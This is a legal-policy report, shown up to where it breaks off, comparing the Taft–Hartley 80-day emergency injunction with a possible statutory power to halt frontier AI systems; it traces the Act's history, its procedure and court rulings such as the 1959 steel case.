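# The Taft–Hartley emergency injunction as a model for government power to halt a dangerous AI system

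## What is the Taft–Hartley emergency injunction, and why compare it with halting AI?

The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 is a US law on relations between employers and unions. Under its national emergency provisions, the president can ask a federal court for an emergency injunction, which suspends a strike or lockout that would imperil the country's health or safety. The injunction can last up to 80 days, and the two sides must try to settle during this cooling-off period. Presidents have intervened under these provisions 37 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley’s National Emergency Provisions* (2023). One of those disputes was the 2002 lockout at 29 Pacific Coast ports.

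In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic, a leading AI company, cut off access to its two most powerful models (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic and several outside analysts then called for clearer rules on when the government may do this. The Taft–Hartley injunction was not designed for software, but it is a drastic, temporary power with rules of this kind and a long record of use.

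In a strike, employees stop work together to put pressure on their employer, while in a lockout the employer puts pressure on employees by keeping them out. An injunction is a court order that requires a person or an organisation to do something or to stop doing it. Courts often have to act before they have heard a whole case, and they can do so with two provisional orders. A temporary restraining order preserves the current situation for a very short time, and courts sometimes issue one before the other side has had a chance to speak. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and binds a party until the court decides the case or the order lapses. Anyone who disobeys an injunction can be fined or jailed for contempt of court.

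### Why Congress took strike injunctions away from the courts

American courts began issuing injunctions against strike activity in the 1880s. *Death by Lethal Injunction* (LeRoy and Johnson, 2001), an openly critical history of the practice, traces the first one to a Massachusetts shoe factory, where strikers had paraded with a banner asking other shoemakers to keep away. The court held that the harm to the owner was continuous, so the owner could get an injunction instead of having to sue afterwards.

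The procedure caused much of the trouble. Injunction suits were civil cases, so strikers could go to jail for contempt without a jury or the other protections of a criminal trial. Often the judge who had written the order also decided whether a striker had broken it. The orders also grew very broad. During one railway strike, a federal court fined a barber for contempt for putting up a shop sign that read "No Scabs Wanted in Here" (a scab is a worker who takes a striker's place), though he had no direct part in the dispute. An appeals court upheld the fine in 1923.

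Edwin Witte, a labour scholar whom LeRoy and Johnson quote at length, thought temporary restraining orders were among the worst abuses. The employer's lawyers drafted them and the judge signed them without hearing testimony. If a hearing later showed that an order was unwarranted or too broad, the correction usually came months afterwards, too late to help the strikers much. A power to shut down an AI service within hours would have the same problem, because an urgent order relies on the applicant's version of the facts, and a mistaken order can do most of its damage before anyone corrects it.

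Congress tried to limit labour injunctions with the Clayton Act of 1914, but the Supreme Court read the new limits so narrowly that contempt cases against union members increased. The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 went further, removing the federal courts' power to issue injunctions in most labour disputes. Its sponsor, Senator Norris, had pointed to 389 labour injunctions in about a decade. The Act also declared that workers should be free to organise without interference from employers. The LPE Project's *The Promise of America's Forgotten Labor Law* notes that Congress adopted nearly the same formula three years later in the National Labor Relations Act, which gave employees a federal right to strike.

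The 1932 ban is still in force and applies broadly. In 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* that Amazon's constitutional challenge against the federal labour board grew out of a labour dispute, so the ban barred an injunction.

### Why Congress brought one back in 1947

The emergency injunction is therefore an exception to a ban. LeRoy and Johnson attribute it to a wave of national strikes in 1946 that they regard as an anomaly. In one dispute that year, the federal government had seized the privately owned coal mines, but the miners struck anyway, defying a restraining order. The Supreme Court ruled that Norris–LaGuardia did not protect the miners, because the government had become their employer by seizing the mines. On that reasoning, a president facing a strike at a private company would have had to take over the company before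 asking a court for an injunction.

Taft–Hartley removed the need for a seizure. Only the Attorney General, at the president's direction, can petition for an emergency injunction, so the law did not give employers back their old power to seek injunctions against strikes. Democrats in Congress still fought the idea. Some doubted that judges should be involved in disputes over wages and hours, which involve no legal rights for a court to decide. Others complained that the proposed board would consist of people with no background in industrial relations. Representative Fogarty of Rhode Island argued that prices were rising fast and that workers who could not strike would have no way to catch up. A pause that looks neutral can hurt one side far more than the other, and a company that has to withdraw its main product for 80 days would probably make the same objection.

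The hardest argument was over the trigger, the condition that lets the president act. Early wording in the House required that a dispute "imminently" threaten a "substantial curtailment" of commerce. In their minority report, Democrats objected that the phrase could stretch to cover anything. They also asked whether a threat becomes imminent while talks are still going tolerably well or only once they have collapsed.

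John F. Kennedy, then in his first term in the House, discussed the same problem with Representative Owens. The text under debate named the national "interest" as well as health and safety. Owens proposed replacing "interest" with "welfare", which had the advantage of appearing in the Constitution. Kennedy opposed both words because they "could cover anything," and argued that health and safety were sufficient grounds for such a drastic remedy. He thought the government should leave a car industry strike alone, for example, because it might well hurt the national interest but would not endanger anyone's health or safety.

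Congress settled on the two words Kennedy had defended, "health" and "safety." Under *29 USC 178*, which governs the court's role, a judge must find that the stoppage affects all or a substantial part of an industry and that it "will imperil the national health or safety."

Kennedy's car strike is a useful example for anyone drafting an AI statute, because it is a costly event that an emergency power should not cover. Comparable AI cases might be a chatbot that embarrasses the government, or a model so cheap that it ruins its domestic competitors. Both could harm the national interest, but neither is obviously a reason to shut a system down.

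The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) asks for a standard system for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. The system would resemble the public catalogue that security engineers use for software flaws, and would give the term "severe risk" a consistent technical meaning. Congress provided no such measure for "national health or safety" in 1947. Senate Democrats complained at the time that the bill did not define which cases would qualify, and they predicted heated arguments over when to act. LeRoy and Johnson conclude that the courts later treated national inconvenience as a danger to national health. If they are right, narrow wording alone did not limit the government's power.

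### What a halt order would act on

In this report, a halt order is any order from a court or government agency to stop offering, running or releasing an AI system. Its effect depends on how companies build and distribute these systems.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can use to run the model. Some companies offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on computers they control and letting users reach the model over the internet, so they can cut everybody off. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. An order to stop releasing an open-weight model does not affect the copies people already have.

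An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with little supervision. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of powers to interrupt machines, that when a user asks a model to send an email, the model only outputs a request. A conventional program, which holds the password to the account, sends the email. Whoever controls that program can therefore stop the agent by revoking its access, whatever the model outputs afterward.

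### The case for borrowing the procedure

The June 2026 directive barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The larger objection, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), was that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Anthropic contested the order but, as Perez records, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it did so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts."

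Compared with that episode, the 1947 procedure looks attractive. It has written conditions for its use, and the president cannot go to court merely by asserting that they have been met. A board of inquiry must first publish a report on the facts of the dispute and each side's position, without recommending a settlement. LeRoy and Johnson explain the publicity as an attempt to mobilise public opinion, which the Senate committee expected to end most disputes within the 80 days. The June 2026 directive, by contrast, was still unpublished when Perez wrote in October.

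The Taft–Hartley procedure also requires a judge to approve the president's request before the order binds anyone, and it limits the order to 80 days. If the 80 days run out without a settlement, the president must report to Congress, which can legislate. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found none that fully specified when a halted system may resume.

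The question is whether Taft–Hartley's written trigger, public report, court approval, fixed time limit and report to Congress would also work for halting an AI system. One reason for doubt is that suspending a dock strike restores normal service, whereas halting a hosted model removes a service that hospitals or software firms may have come to rely on. The cooling-off period also assumes two parties who can bargain their way to a settlement. If the problem is a faulty safeguard, engineers have to repair it, and the government is the complainant rather than a third party waiting for the others to agree.

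Nobody appears to have made this comparison in print, so it has to be built from what presidents, judges and unions did with the Act after 1947 and what governments have done or proposed to do about AI. The closest work is Perez's study, which draws lessons from escalators, chemical plants, railways, the grounding of aircraft and the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" misleads people into treating a legal problem as an engineering one. Even with a shutdown button, somebody has to decide who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts.

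Perez also has some evidence for this view. In 632 of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, a stop would have been possible but the means to carry it out did not exist. In 506 of those, what was missing was legal or institutional authority rather than technology. The figure relies on a coding rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, as Perez warns, but it is still a fair reason to look for legal templates.

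The pattern reverses for autonomous systems, although the numbers are small. Of the 35 such cases involving these systems, which include vehicles and robots as well as software, 30 lacked the technical means to stop the system. A statute modeled on Taft–Hartley could create the missing authority to order a halt, but a court order cannot by itself supply the technical means to carry it out.

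## How does the 80-day procedure work, step by step?

The procedure is set out in five sections of the Taft–Hartley Act, numbered 206 to 210 in the Act and 176 to 180 in Title 29 of the U.S. Code. In *Seafarers International Union of North America Pacific District v. United States* (1962), federal appeals judge Hamley counted fifteen separate actions in these sections. Courts carry out only two of them, issuing the injunction and ending it. The other thirteen fall to the president, a temporary board, the Attorney General, two federal agencies and the parties to the dispute.

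### From the president's opinion to the courtroom

Under section 176, the president must first form the opinion that an actual or threatened strike or lockout affects all or a substantial part of an industry and will imperil the national health or safety. The industry must be engaged in interstate or foreign commerce, or in producing goods for it, which covers most large businesses. Railways and airlines are excluded because they have their own labour statute. Since a threat is enough, the president can act before any work stops.

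The president may also decide to do nothing. In 1997 Bill Clinton stayed out of a strike at United Parcel Service, which reportedly carried 80 percent of all packages moved by ground in the country. He thought there had to be "severe damage to the country" before he stepped in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The UAW-Automakers Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023). Some members of Congress later tried to replace this discretion with a numerical trigger. A bill introduced after the 2014–15 slowdown at West Coast ports would have required the president to appoint a board within 10 days if the value of a region's seaborne imports or exports fell by 20 percent in a month. Such a trigger is easy to check, but a recession could set it off without any strike or lockout.

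The next step is the board of inquiry. Section 177 lets the president choose the number of members and sets no qualifications for them. It sets their pay at $50 a day plus expenses. The board can hold hearings in public or in private, and it can compel witnesses to attend and hand over documents, using powers that Congress borrowed from the Federal Trade Commission's statute.

The president must publish the board's report and send a copy to the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, the agency that helps employers and unions reach agreements. Congress barred this board from recommending a settlement. For a local health care dispute, however, the head of the mediation service can set up a separate kind of board under section 183 of the same title in the U.S. Code, and that board must recommend a settlement.

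The president also sets the deadline for the report, and over time presidents set very short ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969), a chronology of the first 29 cases, gives a range from 24 days in a 1948 meatpacking dispute to less than one day in a 1968 dock strike. In four of the last five cases it covers, the board finished in under a day.

Once the president has received the report, section 178 allows him to direct the Attorney General to petition any federal district court with jurisdiction over the parties for an injunction. The judge must make findings on the same two points as the president, breadth and danger. The judge may not consider who is right about wages or whether the government had a gentler remedy. Hamley read the law as requiring the court to issue the injunction if the evidence supports both findings.

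Section 178 exempts these cases from the Norris–LaGuardia ban on labour injunctions and lets the judge "make such other orders as may be appropriate." It also lets the losing side appeal to the court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to review the case, but appeals are slow compared with an 80-day order. In the *Seafarers* case, the appeals court expedited the appeal, heard argument on 28 May 1962 and ruled the next day, but by then 48 of the 80 days had passed. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, 12 days remained.

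### How 60, 15 and 5 make 80

Under section 179, federal mediators help the two sides during the cooling-off period, but neither side has to accept any of the mediators' proposals.

Meanwhile, the president reconvenes the board of inquiry. If there is still no settlement after 60 days, the board reports again on the parties' current positions, their efforts to settle and the employer's last offer. The president must publish this report too. Within the next 15 days, the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that runs union elections, holds the last-offer vote, a secret ballot in which each employer's workers decide whether to accept its final offer, as the employer words it. The union's last proposal is not on the ballot. The agency then has five days to certify the result to the Attorney General.

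The number 80 appears nowhere in the five sections. It is the sum of these deadlines:

60 days to the second report + 15 days for the vote + 5 days for certification = 80 days.

Under Section 180, the Attorney General must ask the court to discharge the injunction as soon as the result of the employees' vote arrives or the parties settle, whichever happens first, and the court must grant the request. It must do so even if the employees rejected the offer and the danger that justified the injunction remains.

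The statute sets a last day for certifying the vote but no separate deadline for the Attorney General's motion to discharge the injunction, so an injunction could run past 80 days. The first time a president used the procedure, in a 1948 dispute at the Oak Ridge atomic laboratory, the injunction lasted 84 days, from 19 March to 11 June by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' dates. Courts later treated 80 days as the outer limit. In one maritime dispute, the injunction ended when the 80 days ran out, even though one union had boycotted the ballot and the others had not finished voting.

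In the last step, the president sends Congress a "full and comprehensive" report, which must include the board's findings and the vote and may include recommendations. The president must submit it even if the parties have settled. After the Oak Ridge dispute, President Truman used the report to propose a special study of labour relations at government-owned atomic plants.

Presidents mostly ignored the duty to report. Courts granted 25 injunctions through 1968, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found presidential reports for only four disputes. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has never legislated to resolve a dispute under these provisions. The statute sets no penalty for a missing report, and nothing else in the procedure depends on the report, so a president loses little by not filing one. An AI statute that copied this step would need to give the report some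 consequence, for example by requiring it before any further halt order.

### Two calendars: Avco in 1967 and the West Coast ports in 2002

Sections 206 to 210 do not mention temporary restraining orders. The government obtains them under the ordinary rules of the federal courts, and judges have counted the 80 days from the restraining order instead of the preliminary injunction that follows it. In the 1968 dock strike, a New York judge issued a restraining order shortly after 7 p.m. on 1 October. Two weeks later the same judge issued an injunction that prohibited a strike until 7:05 p.m. on 20 December, 80 days after the first order.

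The table applies this count to two disputes. The deadlines for days 60, 75 and 80 follow from the date of the restraining order.

| Step | Avco engine plant, 1967 | West Coast ports, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops | 16 April | 27 September |
| President creates the board of inquiry | 15 April | 7 October |
| Board reports | 15 April | 8 October |
| President directs the Attorney General to sue | 16 April | 8 October |
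| Court issues a restraining order (day 0) | 17 April | 8 October |
| Court issues the preliminary injunction | 25 April | 16 October |
| Second report due (day 60) | 16 June | 7 December |
| Last day for the vote (day 75) | 1 July | 22 December |
| Last day for certification (day 80) | 6 July | 27 December |
| Parties reach agreement | 28 June | November (tentative) |

Only Avco's plant in Stratford, Connecticut, made the engine for the "Huey" helicopters that American forces were flying in Vietnam. Defence officials estimated that another manufacturer would need at least 18 months to take over. In *Executive Order 11344* (1967), issued on a Saturday, President Johnson appointed a Jesuit scholar, a Yale professor and a New York arbitrator to the board. Their deadline to report was Monday in the published order but Sunday in the copy the court reprinted. The board held a hearing in Stratford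 and reported that same Saturday. It found that bargaining had not gone far enough for the two sides to state precisely what they disagreed about.

More than 2,000 employees walked out on a Sunday. The next day, the government filed suit, both sides appeared in court, and the judge granted a restraining order from the bench, as Timbers (1967) recounts in *United States v. Avco Corp*. Employees started returning for the 3 p.m. shift. Eight days later, neither the company nor the unions opposed the preliminary injunction, although a lawyer for one union expressed "philosophical and social" reservations about using the law.

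The injunction prohibited both a strike and a lockout, and it required work to continue at the old rates of pay unless the parties agreed to change them. The unions had to post the order at their headquarters and tell their members to return to work. An individual employee could still quit, because the order applied only to people stopping work together. Judge Timbers also offered to mediate personally and to keep the courthouse open 24 hours a day for mediation, though he conceded that this was a sharp departure from a judge's normal role.

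By day 60 the parties had settled most non-economic issues, but the board's *Second Report to the President* (1967) found no significant progress on the economic ones. The union's leaders had already urged members to reject Avco's last offer, which lacked supplementary unemployment benefits, and the members rejected it on 20 June. A week later a senior Labor Department official called both sides to Washington, where they also met Defense Department officials. The two sides announced an agreement the next day, day 72, and the production workers ratified it on day 77.

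The agreement included the unemployment benefits missing from the last offer and made part of the first pay rise retroactive to 16 April, the day the strike began. The Avco workers therefore did better than Representative Fogarty had feared in 1947, but they had to bargain for the back pay because the statute gave them no right to it.

The 2002 case began when the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents shipping lines and port operators, locked out about 10,500 longshore workers. Their union had begun what it called a safety programme, which the employers said had cut productivity by 60 percent. President Bush, in *Executive Order 13275* (2002), created the board of inquiry ten days into the lockout and gave it until the following day to report. The order also kept the board in existence afterwards so it could prepare the day-60 report if necessary.

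The board held a closed hearing in San Francisco the same day. Its three members, Brock, Hardin and Nolan, identified two main obstacles in their *Report to the President* (2002): who would do the work that new technology created or changed, and whether the senior arbitrator on the docks should come from inside the industry. They noted that the Act did not allow them to make recommendations, but wrote that distrust had poisoned the talks and that they had "no confidence" in a settlement within a reasonable time. Though strictly a prediction, this statement was very useful to a president who wanted to go to court.

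The government sued that day in *United States v. Pacific Maritime Association*, and a few hours later Judge Alsup heard all the parties and granted a restraining order. The employers and the union then agreed to have it converted into a preliminary injunction, while keeping their right to appeal. Alsup believed this was the first such case to arise mainly from a lockout. The injunction also prohibited strikes and slowdowns, because a slowdown would have added to the backlog at the ports. After the negotiators reached a tentative contract, the court discharged the injunction on 18 December, day 71.

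In both cases a judge's order was in force within two days of the president creating the board, so the procedure can move quickly even though it needs a court's approval. That speed limited the fact-finding, because a board with one day can record what each side says but has little time to use its subpoena power or check anything. This was tolerable in these disputes, since everyone agreed that work had stopped and roughly why. In a dispute over whether an AI system is dangerous, the two sides would probably disagree about the facts, and a one-day board would have to take much of the government's or the company's account on trust.

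### Why a court cannot stretch the 80 days

The *Seafarers* case tested the time limit because a voyage can last beyond the 80 days. In March 1962 four West Coast maritime unions began a strike that would have affected some 130 ships. A court issued a restraining order on 11 April, so the 80 days ended on 30 June. Before a voyage, seamen sign a contract called shipping articles, which normally binds them until the ship has finished its work at its last port, so a crew that sailed in June might still be at sea in August.

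The seamen refused to sign unless the articles let them leave at any American port where a strike was under way. The employers rejected the condition, and the ships stayed in port despite the court's order. The district judge then issued a supplemental order requiring the unions to drop the condition, let every voyage run to completion and supply replacement crews where necessary. Some of these duties would have continued after day 80. For instance, the unions could not have held up a ship going from Los Angeles to San Francisco on day 81 to deliver the rest of its cargo.

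The employers defended this on practical grounds. They said nobody would book cargo on a ship that a new strike might strand on its return, so companies would cancel sailings well before the limit and the country would not get the full 80 days of shipping. The appeals court accepted that prediction but still ruled against them. "Congress has not provided the courts with an elastic jurisdiction," Hamley wrote. In the court's view, any waste caused by the fixed limit was a reason for Congress to amend the Act. Even the government, which had asked for the injunction, did not defend the parts of the order that would have lasted beyond the 80 days.

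The ruling depended on the scope of the judge's power to make "other orders." Hamley treated such orders as aids to the main injunction, with the same limits of purpose and time. The court therefore let the supplemental order stand, provided all of it expired with the injunction. It also let the ordinary shipping articles stand, because seamen had signed the same ones before the strike. A seaman who walked off in port after day 80 might be breaking a contract but would not be in contempt of court.

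Alsup relied on the same rule 40 years later when he added the ban on strikes to the 2002 injunction. Under that rule, any side order attached to an AI halt, such as a duty to preserve records or run an extra safety filter, would end with the halt. A legislature that wanted such duties to last longer would have to provide for them separately.

### What the statute leaves out

Nobody can impose a settlement. The mediators can only make suggestions, and the judge has no authority over the merits of the dispute. The old terms of employment continue during the injunction because the court's job is to preserve the situation before the stoppage. If the employees reject the last offer, the union can strike again and the employer can lock the workers out again, which the Congressional Research Service calls "self-help."

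The five sections also give no power to renew the injunction, even if a second stoppage would be just as dangerous as the first. The parties can put off a stoppage further only by agreeing to do so, as they did in a 1967 dispute over electricians at Pacific Coast shipyards. The injunction was due to end on 29 May. Earlier that month, the two sides accepted a proposal from the federal mediators not to strike or lock anyone out before 1 July, a date they later moved to 23 July. They also asked the board of inquiry to make recommendations if necessary, which the statute would not have let it do on its own. The board announced an agreement on 27 June, and the electricians voted to accept it.

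## How closely did judges examine the government's claim of an emergency?

Judges nearly always accepted the government's claim that a stoppage was broad and dangerous enough for an emergency injunction. They usually ruled within days and relied mostly on written statements by officials. The leading precedent on how closely judges must examine the claim comes from the 1959 steel strike.

### The steel strike and the meaning of "health"

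More than 500,000 steelworkers went on strike on 15 July 1959, closing about 85 percent of the country's steel mills. On 19 October the board of inquiry reported that it could not name one important issue on which the two sides agreed. The government sued the next day, and a federal judge in Pennsylvania issued the injunction on 21 October.

The union appealed, and the higher courts suspended the order until they ruled. The strike therefore went on for another 17 days, although the government claimed that each day delayed the missile programme.

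In *United Steelworkers of America v. United States* (1959), the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that "national health" covered the country's general well-being, including its economic health, while the union said it meant the physical health of the population. President Eisenhower had relied on the broad meaning when he appointed the board, warning of danger to "the economic health of the nation."

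The justices did not choose between them, writing that they "need not resolve this question" because the strike's danger to national safety was enough to support the injunction. They also left open whether "safety" covers anything beyond defence.

The trial judge had made five findings about the danger. Four concerned missiles, the space programme, naval shipbuilding, and steel for overseas bases and NATO allies. The fifth was that the strike would hurt millions of small businesses and put millions of people out of work, and so imperil the national health. The majority quoted the first four findings in a footnote and left out the fifth.

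LeRoy and Johnson write that the Supreme Court accepted the government's broad reading of "health," although their footnote quotes the sentence in which the justices declined to decide. They also describe a 1961 shipping strike in which a federal appeals court in New York avoided the same question. The appeals court reasoned that a petroleum shortage would endanger health even on the narrowest reading, since people need fuel for heating and for transporting food and medicine. LeRoy and Johnson's claim that judges stretched "health" to cover inconvenience may fit some trial courts, but the Supreme Court never endorsed the broad reading.

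### Half a million workers and one percent of the steel

Both sides had agreed that the trial judge would decide the case on affidavits (sworn written statements), so nobody cross-examined a witness. Thomas Gates, the acting Secretary of Defense, swore that every further day of the strike would delay the Atlas, Titan and Polaris missiles by a day. A space agency official reported delays of up to seven weeks in building facilities such as tracking centres and rocket test stands. The general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission had seen only minor delays so far, but expected an "appreciable effect" on weapons if the strike continued into 1960.

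The union's best argument was that reopening the whole industry was disproportionate when the government could reopen just the mills that the military needed. Only about 1 percent of American steel went to defence, and some 15 percent of the industry was still running.

Raymond Saulnier, the president's chief economic adviser, answered in an affidavit that defence orders alone would require 25 to 30 hot rolling mills, plus their furnaces and finishing plants. Running these just for defence would be "totally impracticable," he said, because the quantities were small and the cost of starting and stopping was high. The union's economist, Robert Nathan, disagreed in his own affidavit.

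The Court held that the Act did not require the government to design a partial reopening or to prove that one would not work, so it did not need to decide which economist was right.

Justices Frankfurter and Harlan joined the ruling and published a longer explanation a month later. They thought judges should not "canvass the competence of officers of cabinet rank" who give sworn opinions about their own responsibilities. They noted that the president had already judged the danger twice, when he created the board and when he sent the Attorney General to court. His judgment was "not controlling," since the Act tells the court to make its own finding, but they thought a judge would be unreasonable not to give it due weight.

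They also argued that a judge who finds an emergency must issue the injunction, even if a milder remedy seems wiser. Congress had set the length of the order and the steps that would follow, so they reasoned that Congress had already chosen the remedy. They compared the judge to an appeals court asked to enforce a labour board order. If the evidence supports the board's findings, the court does not substitute a different remedy.

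Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, agreed that a court could act to protect national safety, and he gave the president's findings on that point great weight. But he objected to the scope of the order. Nobody had told the court what kind of steel the military lacked, how much it needed, or which mills made it. Douglas asked what authority a court had to send 500,000 workers back if 10,000 or fewer could produce that steel.

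Douglas also read the text differently. The Act gives a court "jurisdiction to enjoin" a strike, and he took this as a grant of power that left the judge free to shape the order. He wrote that a judge who automatically approved the Attorney General's request would be no better than "an IBM machine." Courts had long shaped their orders in pollution cases. In one, the Supreme Court had withheld an injunction against a smelter so that its owners could work out how to install purifying equipment.

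He thought Congress meant "health" to cover "the heating of homes, the delivery of milk, the protection of hospitals," and he quoted Kennedy's remarks about the car strike in support. If the word covered economic welfare, the government could get an injunction against a strike in any important industry.

Douglas conceded that a proper inquiry might show that the whole industry had to reopen, but he wanted the trial judge to hold that inquiry. He cited a 1952 case as an example of the findings he had in mind. The government had stopped a strike at a single plant in Dunkirk, New York, and the court had identified the equipment at stake, which included shells for machinery that produced heavy water for nuclear reactors. The court had also found that other manufacturers would need months to equip themselves to make these products.

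Frankfurter and Harlan answered that requiring the government to trace particular orders to particular mills would cripple the Act, since it could not do so in the time available. That is a fair point about a sudden stoppage but a much weaker one about this strike, because the government had more than three months between the walkout and the lawsuit to find out where its missile steel came from.

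### Was this a job for a court at all?

The US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies," meaning the kind of legal dispute that courts traditionally settle. Unions argued that the Act gave judges a different kind of task. A judge had to decide whether a strike was harmful enough to the country to justify stopping it, which looks like a decision for a legislature or a president. The Act did not declare any strike unlawful or set a standard of conduct for either side.

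The argument had some precedent. LeRoy and Johnson point to a 1930 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to review a radio licensing case. Congress had let a lower court revise the licensing commission's decisions, and the justices held that this made the lower court a kind of senior regulator.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the comparison in the Dunkirk case in 1953. It reasoned that a strike meeting the Act's conditions invades the public's rights, and that courts decide factual questions like whether a strike meets those conditions every day.

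In the steel case, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, admitted that the order resembled the old labour injunctions and said that Congress had partly restored them. Such an order settles the status of a whole group of workers by sending them back to their jobs, but the court still considered this a judicial act. According to *Labor Law*, a Michigan Law Review note on the litigation, the court also rejected the claim that Congress had given legislative or executive functions to the courts.

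The U.S. Supreme Court agreed. It held that the Act gives the public a right to uninterrupted production in vital industries for a limited time, and charges the federal government with protecting that right. A judge grants the injunction only after finding certain facts, and no other agency can revise the judge's decision. Justices Frankfurter and Harlan added that English courts had issued injunctions against public nuisances, such as obstructed harbours and roads, since at least the sixteenth century.

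A statute that asked a judge to find that an AI system endangers public safety would probably survive the same challenge. The task counts as judicial because the judge finds the facts, but this is in some tension with Frankfurter and Harlan's recommendation that judges be very reluctant to doubt the officials who supply those facts.

### The judge who counted the bushels

In the autumn of 1971, strikes closed ports on several American coasts, and President Nixon used the Act. The government also sued Local 418, a Chicago union whose 200 striking members worked inside grain elevators, the silos where traders store grain and load it onto ships. It argued that the strike would keep corn and soybeans from foreign buyers, worsen the trade deficit and force farmers to dump their crops.

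In 1971, Judge Marovitz refused the government's request for an injunction in *United States v. International Longshoremen's Association, AFL-CIO, Local 418*. According to TIME's *The Law*, no court had ever turned the government down in such a case before.

The union had done something that the steelworkers had not. It objected to the government's affidavits, so the judge did not accept them as evidence, and both sides had to call witnesses. That allowed him to test the claim in detail. About 35 million bushels of corn and soybeans would normally have passed through the closed elevators before ice shut the Great Lakes route in mid-December. But a large Chicago elevator was still working and could ship an extra 1 million bushels a week, and two in Milwaukee could handle an extra 2 million each. With six weeks left, that comes to

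(1 + 2 + 2) million bushels a week × 6 weeks = 30 million bushels,

or most of the grain at issue, before counting other open ports such as Toledo and Duluth.

The government cited the steel case to argue that Judge Marovitz should ignore these alternatives. He replied that a steel mill is part of an integrated industry, while corn and soybeans are interchangeable goods that can go through another port. The steelworkers' proposal would also have required a court to choose which mills to open, but in Chicago Marovitz only had to deny the injunction, and the shippers would find other routes themselves.

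He went further than the Supreme Court on the law, holding that economic harm alone could not count as a danger to national health or safety. He had repeatedly asked the government for an earlier injunction that rested on economic harm without some threat to defence, and it had not found one. He also thought this strike caused too little economic harm to justify an injunction, even if such harm did count.

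Marovitz did not treat the small number of strikers as decisive, writing that a strike by two men would matter enormously if they made the firing pins for all the country's rifles. But these 200 men had no connection with defence, and their strike did not affect a substantial part of the maritime industry, so the government failed both of the Act's tests.

Marovitz gave the president's opinion little weight because hardly any federal officials seemed to have examined the Chicago strike. The order creating the board of inquiry did not name Local 418. The board had not invited the union to its hearings and let it state its position only by telephone or telegram. Of the many affidavits, only the one from an assistant secretary of agriculture showed any knowledge of the Chicago strike. Marovitz said he would have had much less latitude in a steel strike or a coast-wide dock strike.

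His refusal was also only a limited defeat for the government. A restraining order had already kept the men at work for more than three weeks, partly by agreement, and judges elsewhere continued to grant injunctions quickly. A month later in New York, Judge Bonsal dictated his findings to the court reporter at the hearing and signed an injunction in the East Coast dock dispute (*United States v. International Longshoremen's Ass'n*, 1971).

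### The coal order of 1978

The other refusal came after a judge had first granted a temporary order. About 160,000 coal miners had been on strike since December 1977. Carter (1978), in *Labor Disputes in the Coal Industry*, told the Attorney General on 9 March that the strike had halted production in almost every major coal state east of the Mississippi. The same day, after conferring with the lawyers that afternoon, Judge Robinson in Washington signed a temporary order sending the miners back to work under their expired contract. It took effect the next morning, according to *Judge tells miners to go to work* (1978), an Associated Press report in the University Daily Kansan.

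Later that month, Robinson declined to extend the temporary restraining order, so the government never got an 80-day injunction.

The government's position had two obvious weaknesses. President Carter had said that coal output was still about half its normal level, and that an energy crisis could be avoided if a moderate number of miners went back. An order was also unlikely to achieve much. NZPA-Reuter's *Carter bid may lead to violence at mines* reported that the union's president, Arnold Miller, had predicted that fewer than half the strikers would obey. The coal case is thus weaker evidence of judicial scrutiny than Chicago, where Marovitz set out the figures and used them to reject the government's case.

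### Did judges defer too much?

LeRoy and Johnson think judges mostly failed to scrutinize the government's claims. In the 1968 dock strike, they complain, the court relied on short affidavits whose writers the union could not cross-examine. The court also cited a $1.2 billion balance-of-payments loss "at annual rates," although nobody had explained why the strike would last a year. In the Avco case, the judge could have asked whether the company had stockpiled helicopter engines before the strike, or how many the army had in reserve. Later economic studies of the steel and dock strikes reinforced LeRoy and Johnson's suspicion that the courts had accepted exaggerated claims.

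They also write that courts gave an impression of bias against labour by granting "eighty percent" of the government's petitions. That figure does not seem to be a share of petitions at all. Their table lists 32 disputes, and elsewhere they count 27 enjoined strikes, which gives 84 percent. But in four of the 32, three in 1948 and one in 1954, no court issued an injunction. If TIME was right that no court had refused one before Chicago, the government presumably never asked for one in those four disputes. Without them the calculation is

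27 injunctions ÷ 28 disputes that reached a court ≈ 96 percent.

Counting the coal strike as a refusal, because Robinson's order was only temporary, would lower this to 26 out of 28, or 93 percent. Either way, the success rate was higher than the figure LeRoy and Johnson cite in their criticism. But a high rate does not prove bias, because presidents chose which disputes to take to court and may have chosen mostly strong cases.

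The usual reply to LeRoy and Johnson is that Congress never wanted a long trial. The U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress had chosen the board's public report, the president's personal responsibility and the time limit, and that judges had to respect those choices. On this view, most of the safeguards are outside the courtroom, and a judge who reopened every question would defeat the purpose of an emergency law.

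This argument is persuasive about the choice of remedy, but much less so about whether there was an emergency, because the board reports on the dispute, not on the danger to the country. The steel board's conclusions, as Frankfurter and Harlan quoted them, were about the failure of bargaining. The president relied on his own departments, and the court then relied on affidavits from the same departments. If the judge does not test those affidavits, quite possibly nobody independent of the president will.

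### What this predicts for a judge looking at an AI model

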